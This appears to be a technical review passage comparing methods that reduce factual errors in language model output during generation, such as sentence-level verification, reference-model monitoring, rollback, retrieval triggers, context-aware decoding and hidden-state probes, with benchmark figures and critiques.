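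1. The model writes one sentence.
2. It lists the sentence's factual details, such as dates, jobs and places, and turns each into a yes/no question.
3. It answers each question with "true", "false" or "not enough information", either from memory or from search results.
4. It corrects details marked false, and rewrites the whole sentence if there was not enough information about a detail.
5. It checks the new version. In long texts, a sentence that still contains an unverifiable detail gets the label "not sure", and the model moves on.

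EVER usually rewrites a sentence only once and then shows the reader any remaining doubt. This avoids giving a false sentence many chances to pass the check, as unlimited rewriting would.

Kang and colleagues tested the system on 183 biographies, with models from 2023. The table gives the FActScores.

| Model | No check, no source | EVER from memory | EVER with search only for checking | Search results before writing, no check | Search results before writing, and EVER |
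|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36.8 | 46.7 | 76.9 | 79.4 | 86.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40.3 | 47.5 | 79.5 | 79.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8 | 75.2 | 94.5 | 92.7 | 95.8 |

Checking from memory added 3 to 10 points. Search results added far more, and the two Llama models did slightly better when given them before writing than when they wrote first and repaired afterwards. When the model already had search results, the checking loop added another 3 to 7 points. Some of the gain may come from rewrites that drop true but hard-to-verify details.

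Such details seem to be common. Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 cases marked "not enough information". In 65% of them, the evidence did not mention the point, so the claim could have been true or false. In another 11%, the evidence settled the question but the system missed it.

More rounds of repair made little difference. GPT-3.5 with search results scored 94.5 after one round, 95.2 after three and 93.8 after four. The loop also helped only slightly with reasoning, although early errors should do the most damage there. On 500 questions that require several facts, checking from memory raised exact matches from 32.6% to 34.7%, or about ten more correct answers.

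In the memory check, the prompt starts each verdict with "According to Wikipedia" to help the model recall what it learned, but the model does not consult Wikipedia. This is worrying because the verdict can look sourced when it comes from the memory of the same model that wrote the answer.

### Checking a complete draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which the model checks its draft after completing it. The model writes the draft, plans questions that would test its claims, answers them and writes a revised answer. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, it answered Chicago, and the final list left her out.

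The questions work better if the model can't see the draft while answering, because it tends to repeat errors it can see. Llama 65B, a model from 2023, scored 55.9 on biographies without checking. When it planned and answered the questions in one prompt that included the draft, it scored 60.8. Answering each question in a separate prompt raised the score to 63.7, and adding an explicit comparison between each answer and the draft raised it to 71.4.

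The average number of claims per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these counts by the scores gives about 9.3 true and 7.3 false claims before, and 8.8 true and 3.5 false after. The method therefore removed nearly four false claims while losing about half a true one, a much better trade-off than merging drafts achieved on LongFact. The trade-off was less favourable on a set of list questions. The average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right ones also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

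List questions also suit the method unusually well. Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly. Asking where Clinton was born is easier than asking for a list of people born in New York, because most biographies give their subject's birthplace but few texts are organised by birthplace. A question about the chemist's birth year can't be turned around in this way to make it easier. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, particularly in fields such as engineering that depend on detailed and changing information.

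The form of the question had a smaller effect. On a harder set of lists, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed in some examples that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question proposed. EVER relies on yes/no questions, so switching to open ones might improve its results.

Kang and colleagues argue from their Llama 65B result that repairing each sentence beats checking a whole draft, because EVER scored 72.9 and Chain-of-Verification 71.4. But they copied the second score from Dhuliawala and colleagues, who used a different automatic scorer. The choice of scorer can change a score by far more than 1.5 points. PerplexityAI's biographies, for example, scored 61.6 in one paper and 71.2 in the other. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether sentence-by-sentence repair is better. Early repair may also have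 little advantage in biographies, because the falsified openings in GPT-4o's biographies showed that an early error does little harm to later sentences.

### Monitoring Decoding

Monitoring Decoding, the 2025 method from Chang and colleagues, checks much smaller units. The writing model adds three tokens at a time, and a larger reference model then computes its own probability for each. If that probability is much lower than the writing model's, the method treats this as a sign that the writing model is overconfident.

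Let *p* be the writer's probability for a token given the text before it, and *p*\* the reference model's. For a group of *m* tokens, the score is

$$r = \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s \, \frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)}$$

The weight *w*ₛ is 1 divided by the number of answer tokens that come before token *s*, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. The system accepts the group if *r* exceeds a threshold γ₀ (between 0 and 1) multiplied by the sum of the weights. After the first few tokens, this is the same as requiring the weighted average of the ratios to exceed γ₀:

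$$\frac{\sum_{s} w_s \, p^*(y_s)/p(y_s)}{\sum_{s} w_s} > \gamma_0$$

The division cancels most of the weights' effect. Chang and colleagues intended the weights to give early tokens more importance, but 20 tokens into an answer the three weights are almost equal, at 0.050, 0.048 and 0.045.

Suppose the new tokens are "born in 1912" and the two models give the same probabilities for the first two, so their ratios are 1. The writer gives 1912 a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.06, a ratio of 0.1. The weighted average is about 0.71, so a threshold of 0.8 rejects the group and a threshold of 0.7 accepts it. A high ratio on another token can also offset the low one. If the writer had given "born" a probability of 0.3 and the reference model 0.9, the ratio of 3 would raise the average to 1.4, and both thresholds would accept the group despite the doubtful year.

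When a group fails, the system goes back to the start of the group and tries the writer's two most probable tokens. It then extends each version with two more candidates, scores the results with the same ratio and keeps the best two. After the third token it keeps only the best version. This search can find "1915" if that is the writer's second most probable token, but not if it is the third. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved with more candidates, but only slowly beyond six.

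The ratio is a questionable way to rank replacements because it favors tokens to which the writer gives a low probability. If the writer gives 1912 and 1915 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.35, the ratios are 0.67 and 1.17. The search then ranks 1915 above 1912, although both models give 1912 a higher probability.

Despite this, the method improved on greedy decoding in all 12 of Chang and colleagues' comparisons. It also beat every other method they tested, including Integrative Decoding and Universal Self-Consistency. The TruthfulQA figures combine truth and informativeness, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

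| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 37.9 → 44.1 | 42.4 → 46.1 | 43.6 → 50.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64.8 → 72.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 54.0 → 64.6 |
| NQ-Open | 36.6 → 40.5 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 23.0 → 31.0 |
| GSM8K | 24.2 → 27.5 | 81.4 → 85.2 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

The smaller gains are uncertain. The TruthfulQA test used 409 questions, so Llama 3's improvement there is about 15 answers. The TriviaQA gains of 7 to 11 points are more certain because that test used 1,200 questions.

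With Llama 2 on TriviaQA, Monitoring Decoding took 114 milliseconds per token, 5.7 times as long as greedy decoding. Integrative Decoding took 9.2 times as long in the same test. The paper also gives Monitoring Decoding's speed as 19 tokens per second, which would make it only 2.7 times slower than greedy decoding. The two figures are inconsistent, because 114 milliseconds per token is about 9 tokens per second.

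Chang and colleagues argue that a few crucial tokens cause most hallucinations, so a system doesn't need to resample whole answers. But their system regenerated 10% to 39% of the tokens, depending on the model and test. Some of those tokens were probably harmless but in the same group as a suspect token.

### Letting the larger model write

The reference models were Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 2 27B, each roughly ten times the size of the model it monitored. Anyone who can run Monitoring Decoding can therefore also run the reference model alone, which would probably give better answers. Chang and colleagues compared their method with other ways of using the small model, but not with the large model alone.

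Having a large model monitor a small one does not save computation compared with letting the large model write the answer. The arithmetic needed for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, whether the model is reading the token or writing it. If the small model needs 7 units per token and the large one needs 70, letting the large model write takes 70 units per token, while monitoring takes at least 77 because the large model has to read everything the small one writes.

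Monitoring can save time, however, because a model can read three tokens at once in about the time it needs to write one. If each step of the large model takes ten times as long as a step of the small one, the small model writes three tokens in 3 time units and the large model checks them in 10, for a total of 13. The large model alone would need 30. Searching for replacements reduces this saving. In measurements, monitoring took 5.7 times as long as writing with the small model alone, so at the assumed ratio it would be a little less than twice as fast as the large model.

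Speculative decoding offers a similar saving. A small model proposes several tokens, and a large model processes them together. The system accepts each token with probability *p*\*/*p*, or always if the ratio is above 1. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's distribution. The resulting text provably has the same distribution as text written by the large model alone. Monitoring Decoding uses a similar ratio but lacks this guarantee, so it is worth choosing for accuracy only if the two models together are more accurate than the large one alone.

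That is possible, since the small model is sometimes right where the large one is wrong. But the largest gain in the table, 19 points for Gemma on school mathematics, looks more like the result of adding a 27-billion-parameter model's ability to a 2-billion-parameter model. The method makes more sense where developers have tuned a small model for a particular style or task and want to keep most of its wording.

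As with any cross-model check, this method won't catch an error that both models learned, and two models from the same family probably share many such errors. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't correct facts missing from the models' training data, and they suggest adding an external source.

### Going back to an earlier point

*DSVD* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes dynamic self-verify decoding, in which the model checks its own text while writing, without a second model. When it detects a wrong token, the system rolls back, which means it returns to an earlier point and writes the text again from there. Other systems use a probe on the model's internal state to decide when to roll back.

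*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a rollback for models that caption images. The system waits until the model has finished naming an object, so that it doesn't score a partial name. If the object's risk score is above a threshold, the system restores the stored calculations from just before the name, so nothing earlier needs recomputing. It then bans the name and its synonyms and lets the model continue. A lower threshold removes more invented objects but also more real ones.

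Going back a fixed distance is not always enough. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) applies rollback to translating computer programs. Its method first returns to the start of the faulty statement and tells the model what went wrong. If the same fault keeps coming back, it returns to the start of the surrounding block or function, because the cause may be an earlier line. Similarly, if a biography names the wrong person, the model needs to go back to where it named them, not just rewrite the latest sentence.

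These two systems check text against something outside the writing model's memory, either the image or the results of testing the code. A model that checks facts from memory has no such outside source. If the system bans 1912 as the chemist's birth year, the model is left with 1915 and 1921 at equal probabilities, so it can only pick between them at random, even if the ban is correct.

Ryu and colleagues also apply their objection to self-checking to DSVD, since the model verifies and corrects its text with the same internal representations. They further object that the system acts only after an error occurs. However, rollback deletes the wrong token and everything after it, so acting late mainly wastes time.

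### What a repair can spoil

A repair can remove an error and damage the answer at the same time. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) measured both effects in *RARR*, a paper on editors that revise a finished draft using search results. Their editor, also called RARR, writes questions about the draft, searches the web for answers and edits only where the evidence disagrees with the draft. It rejects very large edits. They compared it with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on single sentences from Wikipedia, and gave both the same evidence.

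Annotators judged 150 drafts of each type. "Attribution" is the average percentage of a draft's sentences that the evidence fully supports. "Intent kept" is the percentage of drafts that fully kept their original intent after editing.

| Drafts | EFEC: attribution | EFEC: intent kept | RARR: attribution | RARR: intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4 → 48.3 | 16.0 | 35.4 → 43.4 | 90.0 |
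| Chains of reasoning | 24.5 → 51.7 | 6.0 | 24.5 → 31.5 | 92.6 |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 → 48.7 | 39.7 | 13.2 → 28.3 | 95.6 |

On factual questions, EFEC raised attribution by 12.9 points and RARR by 8.0, so EFEC would look better if attribution were the only measure. But EFEC often got its higher score by cutting the draft down to one sentence. One draft about an Indian pay commission named the chairman, gave the founding year as 2014, and misdated the commission's report to 2016. EFEC kept only the founding year, while RARR changed 2016 to 2015 and kept everything else. As Gao, Dai and colleagues point out, an editor could reach full attribution by replacing any draft with the text of a retrieved document.

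Because RARR edits cautiously, it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence, including invented ones. Irrelevant evidence can also lead it to make wrong edits. In one example, RARR checked a draft's correct statement that a police drama aired on NBC from 1988. It found a page about reruns on another channel, MeTV, and changed the network.

A chain of reasoning is especially awkward to repair once it is finished, so correcting errors early has a clear advantage over editing the whole draft. One draft included the argument that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged. A system that checked each sentence could have corrected the premise before the model wrote the conclusion.

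More recent work has found the same gap between removing errors and producing good answers. In *HalluClean*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5 plan how to check an answer, carry out the check and revise the answer based on the result. On general questions, this removed 72.5% of the hallucinations, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, but only 25.5% of the hallucinated answers became acceptable, meaning close enough in wording and meaning to a reference answer. In the same test, Mündler and colleagues' method removed about half as many hallucinations (38.0%) but made almost as many answers acceptable (24.0%). A similarity score can reject a correct answer with unusual wording, so 25.5% may be too low, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

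Huang recommends counting corrections separately from new errors. Suppose a draft has 80 true claims and 20 false ones, and a repair corrects eight of the false claims but makes four true ones false. Precision rises from 80% to 84%, which hides that the repair introduced one error for every two it corrected. Huang also recommends giving the compared methods equal computation or time, because a method that can return to an error has more chances to correct it than one that writes straight through.

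### Text the reader has already seen

Most chat services stream their answers, showing the text while the model is writing it. The system cannot replace a sentence unnoticed once a reader has seen it, so rollback works only on text that the system has not yet shown.

Developers often add checks to a chatbot as guardrails, which are rules outside the model that inspect its output. One deployed guardrail samples two more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and has a language model judge whether they agree with the first. If they don't, the guardrail can block the answer and have the chatbot say it doesn't know, or add a warning that the answer may be wrong. It needs the complete answer to do either, so blocking works only if the service hasn't shown any of the answer yet. A warning can follow a streamed answer, but by then the reader has already seen any false statement.

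At 50 tokens per second, holding back a 500-token answer until it is complete makes the reader wait ten seconds. The service can generate the two extra answers at the same time, because they depend only on the prompt, so only the comparison adds to the wait. Holding back one 25-token sentence takes half a second plus the time for the check. Reading that sentence takes about five seconds, so if the service can write and check the next one in less time, the reader may notice only the first delay. EVER's checks were much too slow for this in 2023, when GPT-3.5 took more than three minutes to write a biography and check it from memory.

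Another drawback of showing each sentence as soon as it passes is that the system has to correct earlier mistakes openly, for example if it detects at the fifth sentence that the first one named the wrong person. Chain-of-Verification avoids this by keeping the draft hidden and streaming only the revised answer, but it does not check the revised answer.

Guardrails can also fail without the reader noticing. The one described above needs a model service that can return several answers to one request. If the service can't do that, the guardrail logs a warning for the developers and reports that it found no hallucination.

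## Holding the text to a source as it is written

A system with a trusted document or database can check text against that source instead of more samples from the model, and several methods do this while the model is writing. They are designed to keep the text faithful to the source, so the text is only as factual as the source is.

### Rejecting unsupported words in a summary

Summarisation is the simplest case, because the whole source is in the prompt. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traced many hallucinations to the reference summaries that models learn from. In a sample of BBC reference summaries, about 18% of the words had no direct support in the article. Of 43 summaries about football transfers, all gave the player's full name and 88% gave his position, often without support from the article. BART, then one of the best summarisation models, had learned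 to fill in these details, and it called a striker named Brian Graham "midfielder Scott Graham".

Their system, Pinocchio, adds a check to beam search:

1. BART proposes the most probable next tokens for each partial summary.
2. The system runs eight simple checks on each token. A token can pass because BART is confident of it, because it resembles the part of the article to which BART is giving most weight, or because it is a very common word. Passing one check is enough.
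3. The system discards tokens that fail every check.
4. If no token is left, it deletes the last token of each partial summary, bans the versions it has just abandoned and searches again.
5. If it has to step back too often, it gives up and returns no summary. It also drops a finished summary that needed several steps back and has many uncertain words.

These checks work on unfinished sentences because they look for signs of support for a single token. For the same reason, every word of a sentence can pass even when the sentence as a whole is false. Among 20 faulty outputs that King and colleagues examined, about a fifth changed the meaning when paraphrasing, and another fifth treated two different things as the same. A wrong word can also pass because BART predicts it with high confidence.

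Human annotators rated the results on news articles and on descriptions of scientific concepts.

| | BART, news | Pinocchio, news | BART, concepts | Pinocchio, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries written | 282 | 211 | 268 | 207 |
| Fully consistent with the source | 28.7% | 42.2% | 20.9% | 39.6% |
| Number fully consistent | 81 | 89 | 56 | 82 |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 4.79 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 4.34 |

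On news, the number of fully consistent summaries barely rose, but the number with some inconsistency fell from 201 to 122. Much of that drop came from articles for which Pinocchio returned no summary. These were somewhat worse cases than average, since BART's summaries of them had scored 0.44 points below its mean for consistency on the five-point scale. On the larger automatic test sets, Pinocchio returned nothing for 26% of the BBC articles and 60% of the scientific concepts, but for under 1% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose reference summaries stay close to the original wording. King and colleagues set the thresholds by hand for each dataset, and those thresholds did not carry over to another summariser.

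A system can also require certain words instead of forbidding others. *Constrained Abstractive Summarization* (2020) required summaries to include terms from the article. In some of its examples, the required terms made a consistent summary inconsistent with the article. The method generally did better when people chose the terms.

### Comparing predictions with and without the document

Even with the right document in the prompt, a model may repeat what it learned in training. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022 and asked how many there had been. It answered "Two", as its older training data would suggest.

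Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without. Let *p*₁(*v*) be the probability of token *v* with the document and *p*₀(*v*) its probability without it. The new probability is

$$\tilde{p}(v) \propto p_1(v) \left( \frac{p_1(v)}{p_0(v)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the document makes more likely, and *α* sets how much the ratio counts. With *α* = 0, this is ordinary decoding. Suppose a document gives the chemist's birth year as 1915, and *α* is 1.

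| Year | Without the document | With the document | *p*₁² / *p*₀ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 1915 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1921 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Greedy decoding with the document in the prompt would still produce 1912, although 1915 has a higher adjusted probability. The ratio can also promote an implausible token. A token with a probability of 0.02 with the document and 0.0002 without it would score 2 in the fourth column, higher than every year in the table. As Huang notes, some contrastive methods therefore consider only tokens that are already reasonably probable.

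With the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, the method raised an automatic consistency score for CNN and Daily Mail summaries from 76.8 to 87.8. It also raised the share of correct answers on NQ-Swap from 9.6% to 37.7%. That test uses passages in which the answer to a question has been replaced with another name, and the new name counts as correct. A higher score therefore means that the model repeats more false statements when the document contains them.

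### When the document is wrong or beside the point

If the chemist was really born in 1912 and the document has a misprint, the calculation above is the same, and the method replaces a correct year with a wrong one. Huang notes more generally that the token most dependent on the passage may be the passage's own error, so faithfulness and factual error can rise together.

A document can mislead a model even if it contains no mistakes. Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, asked a model when the United States normalised relations with China, and it correctly answered 1 January 1979. When they added a passage about the process that mentioned "a major announcement in 1978", the model answered 1978 with both ordinary and context-aware decoding. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, also changed some correct answers to wrong ones when given passages of this kind.

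Context-aware decoding can also do harm when the passage is accurate. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, tested it on six models with up to 14 billion parameters. It raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradict what the models had learned, but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary, accurate passages. On the latter, it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that normal sampling answered correctly.

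How far a system should follow the document depends on how reliable the document and the model's memory are. Suppose that a document is right 95% of the time, that the model is right about obscure people 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When only one of them is right, it will be the document 93% of the time (0.95 × 0.4 against 0.6 × 0.05). If the model is right 98% of the time, as it might be for a famous fact, that figure falls to 28%, so no single value of *α* suits both situations.

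Tao and Agrawal therefore switch between the model's probabilities with the document and those without it. If the two are similar and the model is confident without the document, the system uses the probabilities without it. Otherwise it uses those with the document, and it uses a contrastive formula only when these are indecisive, which happened for 1–2% of tokens. The switch preserved many answers that the model already knew well. But on 100 questions with misleading passages, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% without the passage, 29% with it and 31% with the switch. The rule may be at fault, because a misleading passage changes the model's probabilities a lot, and the system uses the passage when the change is large.

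Lee and colleagues reduce the harm by splitting the comparison in two. They compare the full prompt with one that has an unrelated passage, and with another that keeps the passage but adds an instruction to ignore it. The effect of the instruction is much weaker when the passage agrees with the model's memory, so strengthening it does little harm there. The method gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones, and it spoiled 3.7% of correct answers instead of 7.1%. It processes three prompts for every token.

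A broader comparison found the same trade-off. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of controlling how models use documents, including two contrastive decoding methods, on up to 11 models. No method handled both relevant and irrelevant passages well, and on the two more realistic datasets the average gain over using no method was close to zero. Several methods scored nearly perfectly on short, artificial contradictions, which are the easiest tests to build.

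### Correcting a large model with a small one

*SFAD* (Chen, Wang and Hu, 2026) presents Speculative Factuality-Aware Decoding, which builds on speculative decoding, where a large model checks a small model's proposals. The method is meant to save time and to intervene only where the large model is departing from the document. The main experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

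The small model first learned to follow documents from about 36,000 examples. Each pairs a faithful answer with an unfaithful one, and training makes the faithful answer more probable relative to the other. In the part of the data created for the study, the unfaithful answers are correct statements with names swapped, numbers changed or relationships reversed. In one example, the footballer Yoshinori Muto graduates from Vitesse Arnhem, a club mentioned in the article, instead of from Keio University.

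When the system writes, it does the following for each token:

1. Both models read the document and the text so far, and compute their probabilities for the next token.
2. The system measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It measures the small model's certainty, which is 1 if all the probability is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly over the vocabulary.
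4. It multiplies the two numbers. If the product is below 0.5, ordinary speculative decoding continues.
5. If the product is 0.5 or more, the system raises the large model's scores for tokens that the small model favours, and draws the next token from the result.

In one example, the models differed by 0.89 and the small model's certainty was 0.97. The product was 0.86, so the system intervened. At other tokens the models differed by 0.52–0.58, but the certainty was only about 0.3. The system did not intervene there, since the difference was probably only in wording.

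The correction in step 5 changes the raw score *z* of each token to

$$z^*_v = z^{\text{large}}_v + \lambda \max(0,\; z^{\text{small}}_v - z^{\text{large}}_v)$$

where *λ* grows from 0.5 at the threshold towards 1. It applies only to tokens at least a tenth as probable as the small model's first choice. Without that limit, the text was about as faithful but less fluent. One weakness of the formula is that adding a constant to all of a model's raw scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, so the difference between two models' scores depends partly on an arbitrary offset.

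The table gives exact matches for HotpotQA and automatic faithfulness scores for the other tests. The last three require long answers.

| Test | Qwen3 14B | With the method | Llama 3.1 8B | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 41.8 | 52.2 | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| XSum summaries | 72.9 | 87.4 | 71.2 | 85.7 |
| CLAPNQ | 59.7 | 90.9 | 57.9 | 68.5 |
| ExpertQA | 51.3 | 71.1 | 49.6 | 62.4 |
| HAGRID | 57.6 | 82.0 | 55.9 | 66.2 |

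The gains on long answers were 20 to 31 points for Qwen but only 10 to 13 for Llama, so the most striking results may depend on the pair of models. The speed figures are also hard to reconcile. In a test on 200 conflicts between memory and document, the system wrote 2.48 times as fast as the large model alone. In the main results, it took 0.78 to 0.87 times as long as the large model, which makes it only about 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. At either speed, it was faster than context-aware decoding, which took twice as long as normal.

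On those 200 conflicts, faithfulness was 85.2, compared with 63.5 for the best of the other decoding methods. However, about 12,000 of the training examples came from the same collection as the test, and the other methods had no training. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut the score to 62.4. Because the training rewards agreement with the document, the small model is likely to push the large one towards a misprinted date as strongly as towards a correct one.

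### Searching when the next sentence looks doubtful

All these methods need a suitable document from the start. One search based on the user's question may find nothing about a detail that comes up in the tenth sentence. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, introduced FLARE, which searches during writing:

1. The model writes a tentative next sentence.
2. If every token in it has a probability above a threshold, the system keeps the sentence.
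3. Otherwise, the system builds a search query from the sentence and retrieves documents.
4. The model writes the sentence again with those documents in the prompt.

The search query leaves out the doubtful words or turns them into a question. If the model has tentatively written that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, searching for the whole sentence may bring up pages about that university. Asking which university Biden attended is more likely to find the correct one, the University of Delaware.

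With a GPT-3.5 model, FLARE answered 51.0% of a set of two-step questions correctly, compared with 39.4% for a single search and 28.2% for no search. Looking ahead was an important part of this gain. When the system searched before every sentence, it scored 48.8% with the tentative next sentence as the query and 39.0% with the previous sentence. On open-ended summaries, FLARE gained only about one point over a single search, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two further datasets.

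Newer tests of FLARE have been less favourable. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, ran it with Llama 3.1 8B on six question sets. It did better than a single search on two sets and worse on four, and it called the model two to five times per question instead of once. A simpler rule, which searches once only if the model's first complete answer looks uncertain, did at least as well as always searching on all six sets, though its lead was mostly a point or less. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, tested FLARE with three sizes of OLMo 2 on two question sets, and a single search did better in all six combinations.

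Low probability is an imperfect trigger for a search, because an unusual but harmless word can set one off. If 3% of harmless tokens fall below the threshold, a correct sentence of 25 tokens has a 53% chance of triggering a search. Confident errors also go unchecked, because they don't trigger one. Min, Zhang and colleagues give an example from DRAGIN, a later method of the same kind, in which the model was confident about a wrong film director, Mario Camerini, but uncertain about "II", which it only had to copy from the question. The signal still has some value, since in *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) answers written without a search became less accurate as the permitted level of uncertainty rose.

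QuCo-RAG decides when to search by using counts from training data instead of the model's confidence. It searches before writing if the names in the question are rare in a 4-trillion-token collection. After each sentence, it searches again if the sentence connects two names that never occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in that collection. With the largest OLMo 2 model, this method answered 46.8% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 37.4% for a single search. The counts also helped with models whose training data is secret, including GPT-5-chat, because large web collections overlap. But the counts measure only whether two names occur together. The chemist's name may appear near "Uppsala" because she once lectured there, and the system would then accept Uppsala as her birthplace.

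### Choosing the evidence before the sentence

A model can retrieve the right page and still use the wrong part of it. Span-first writing gives the model less text to choose from. The system selects short passages, or spans, from the documents, groups those that belong in one sentence, and has the model write each sentence from its group. For the chemist, one group might hold a line about her birth and another a line about her degree. Huang points out that each sentence can then be traced to its sources, so a reader can check it against a line or two instead of a whole document.

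The last step determines how strict the constraint is. If the model has to quote the span, a program can confirm with a simple search that the words occur in the source. If it may paraphrase, it can still change the meaning, so someone has to check whether the span supports the new sentence.

Traces also help when sources disagree, because several retrieved pages may repeat one original article and should not count as independent evidence. Labelling where each passage came from has only a small effect on its own, though. In an experiment that Huang reviews, labels distinguishing retrieved passages from the model's own text raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 points on another.

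### Following paths in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links, such as "the chemist – studied at – Lund University" and "Lund University – located in – Lund". A path is a chain of these links. In graph-constrained decoding, the system collects the paths that start from the people or things in the question and arranges their tokens in a tree. As the model writes, the system gives zero probability to every token that would leave the tree and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

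This rule works on unfinished text without estimating how it will end, because the tree contains every permitted ending. Greedy decoding can still follow a poor path when a better one is available, as it can without the tree. The rescaling also hides the model's uncertainty. If the tree has only one university after "studied at", that university gets a probability of 1, even if the model gave it only 0.05.

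### What a hard constraint can guarantee

If the software enforces the rule correctly, every quotation is guaranteed to be in the document and every link in a path is guaranteed to be in the graph. A probability threshold or a second model's score cannot guarantee this. But the guarantee covers only the quotation or path itself. If the model then writes an ordinary sentence based on it, that sentence can contain new errors.

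A genuine quotation can also describe the wrong person. If the document reads "Her brother was born in Uppsala in 1912, and she followed three years later", the words "born in Uppsala in 1912" pass the test but do not describe the chemist. Similarly, the path in the graph from the chemist through Lund University to Lund is valid but does not show where she was born. And if whoever built the graph copied a misprinted birth year into it, the constraint rules out the correct year, even if the model is sure of it.

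A gap in the source is just as serious. If the graph has no birth year for the chemist, every permitted path leads to some other fact, so the developers have to add a way for the model to report that the answer is missing. The model may still not use this option. Lee and colleagues gave their six models passages that lacked the answer and told them to reply "unknown" in such cases. The models did so 44% of the time with normal sampling and 50% of the time with the two-part comparison.

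## Reading and changing the model's internal state

A model's intermediate calculations can be read at every token, even when no source documents are available, and without the delay of generating extra samples. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. This list is the token's hidden state at that layer. The hidden state at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

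A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as likely error, from a hidden state *h*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a weight for each number in the list and converts the weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *b* is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Researchers have tried to use hidden states for detection, prediction and control. Detection means marking the year as doubtful once the model has written "She was born in 1912". Prediction means warning of a likely error at "She was born in", before the model writes the year. Control means changing the hidden state at that point so that the model writes the right year. A signal can work for detection or prediction and be useless for control, because it may accompany the error without causing it.

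### Estimating disagreement from one answer

Semantic entropy usually takes about ten samples per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to estimate it from a single hidden state:

1. The model writes its most probable answer to a question, and the system stores a hidden state.
2. The model writes ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and the system computes their semantic entropy.
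3. A threshold divides the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group.
4. A linear probe learns to tell the two groups apart from the stored hidden states.

This training doesn't require anyone to know the correct answers. The finished probe distinguished high from low entropy with an AUC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. It did almost as well with a hidden state from the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

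The probe may have reached some of its highest values only by recognising the type of question, because one set of biomedical questions contains many yes/no questions, which leave little room for disagreement. A better test added to each TriviaQA question a passage containing the answer. The accuracy of Llama 2 7B rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had not been trained with such passages.

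Kossen and colleagues also used the entropy probes to find wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained on whether answers were right. The two kinds did about equally well on familiar question sets. On unfamiliar ones, the entropy probes had an average AUC 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain the model's uncertainty more directly than they contain the truth. Drawing ten samples still worked better than the probes.

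An entropy probe also has the main weakness of self-consistency. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, as it did when it mistook a footballer for a baseball player, that answer is labeled low-entropy in the probe's training data. The probe then learns to classify similar errors as safe.

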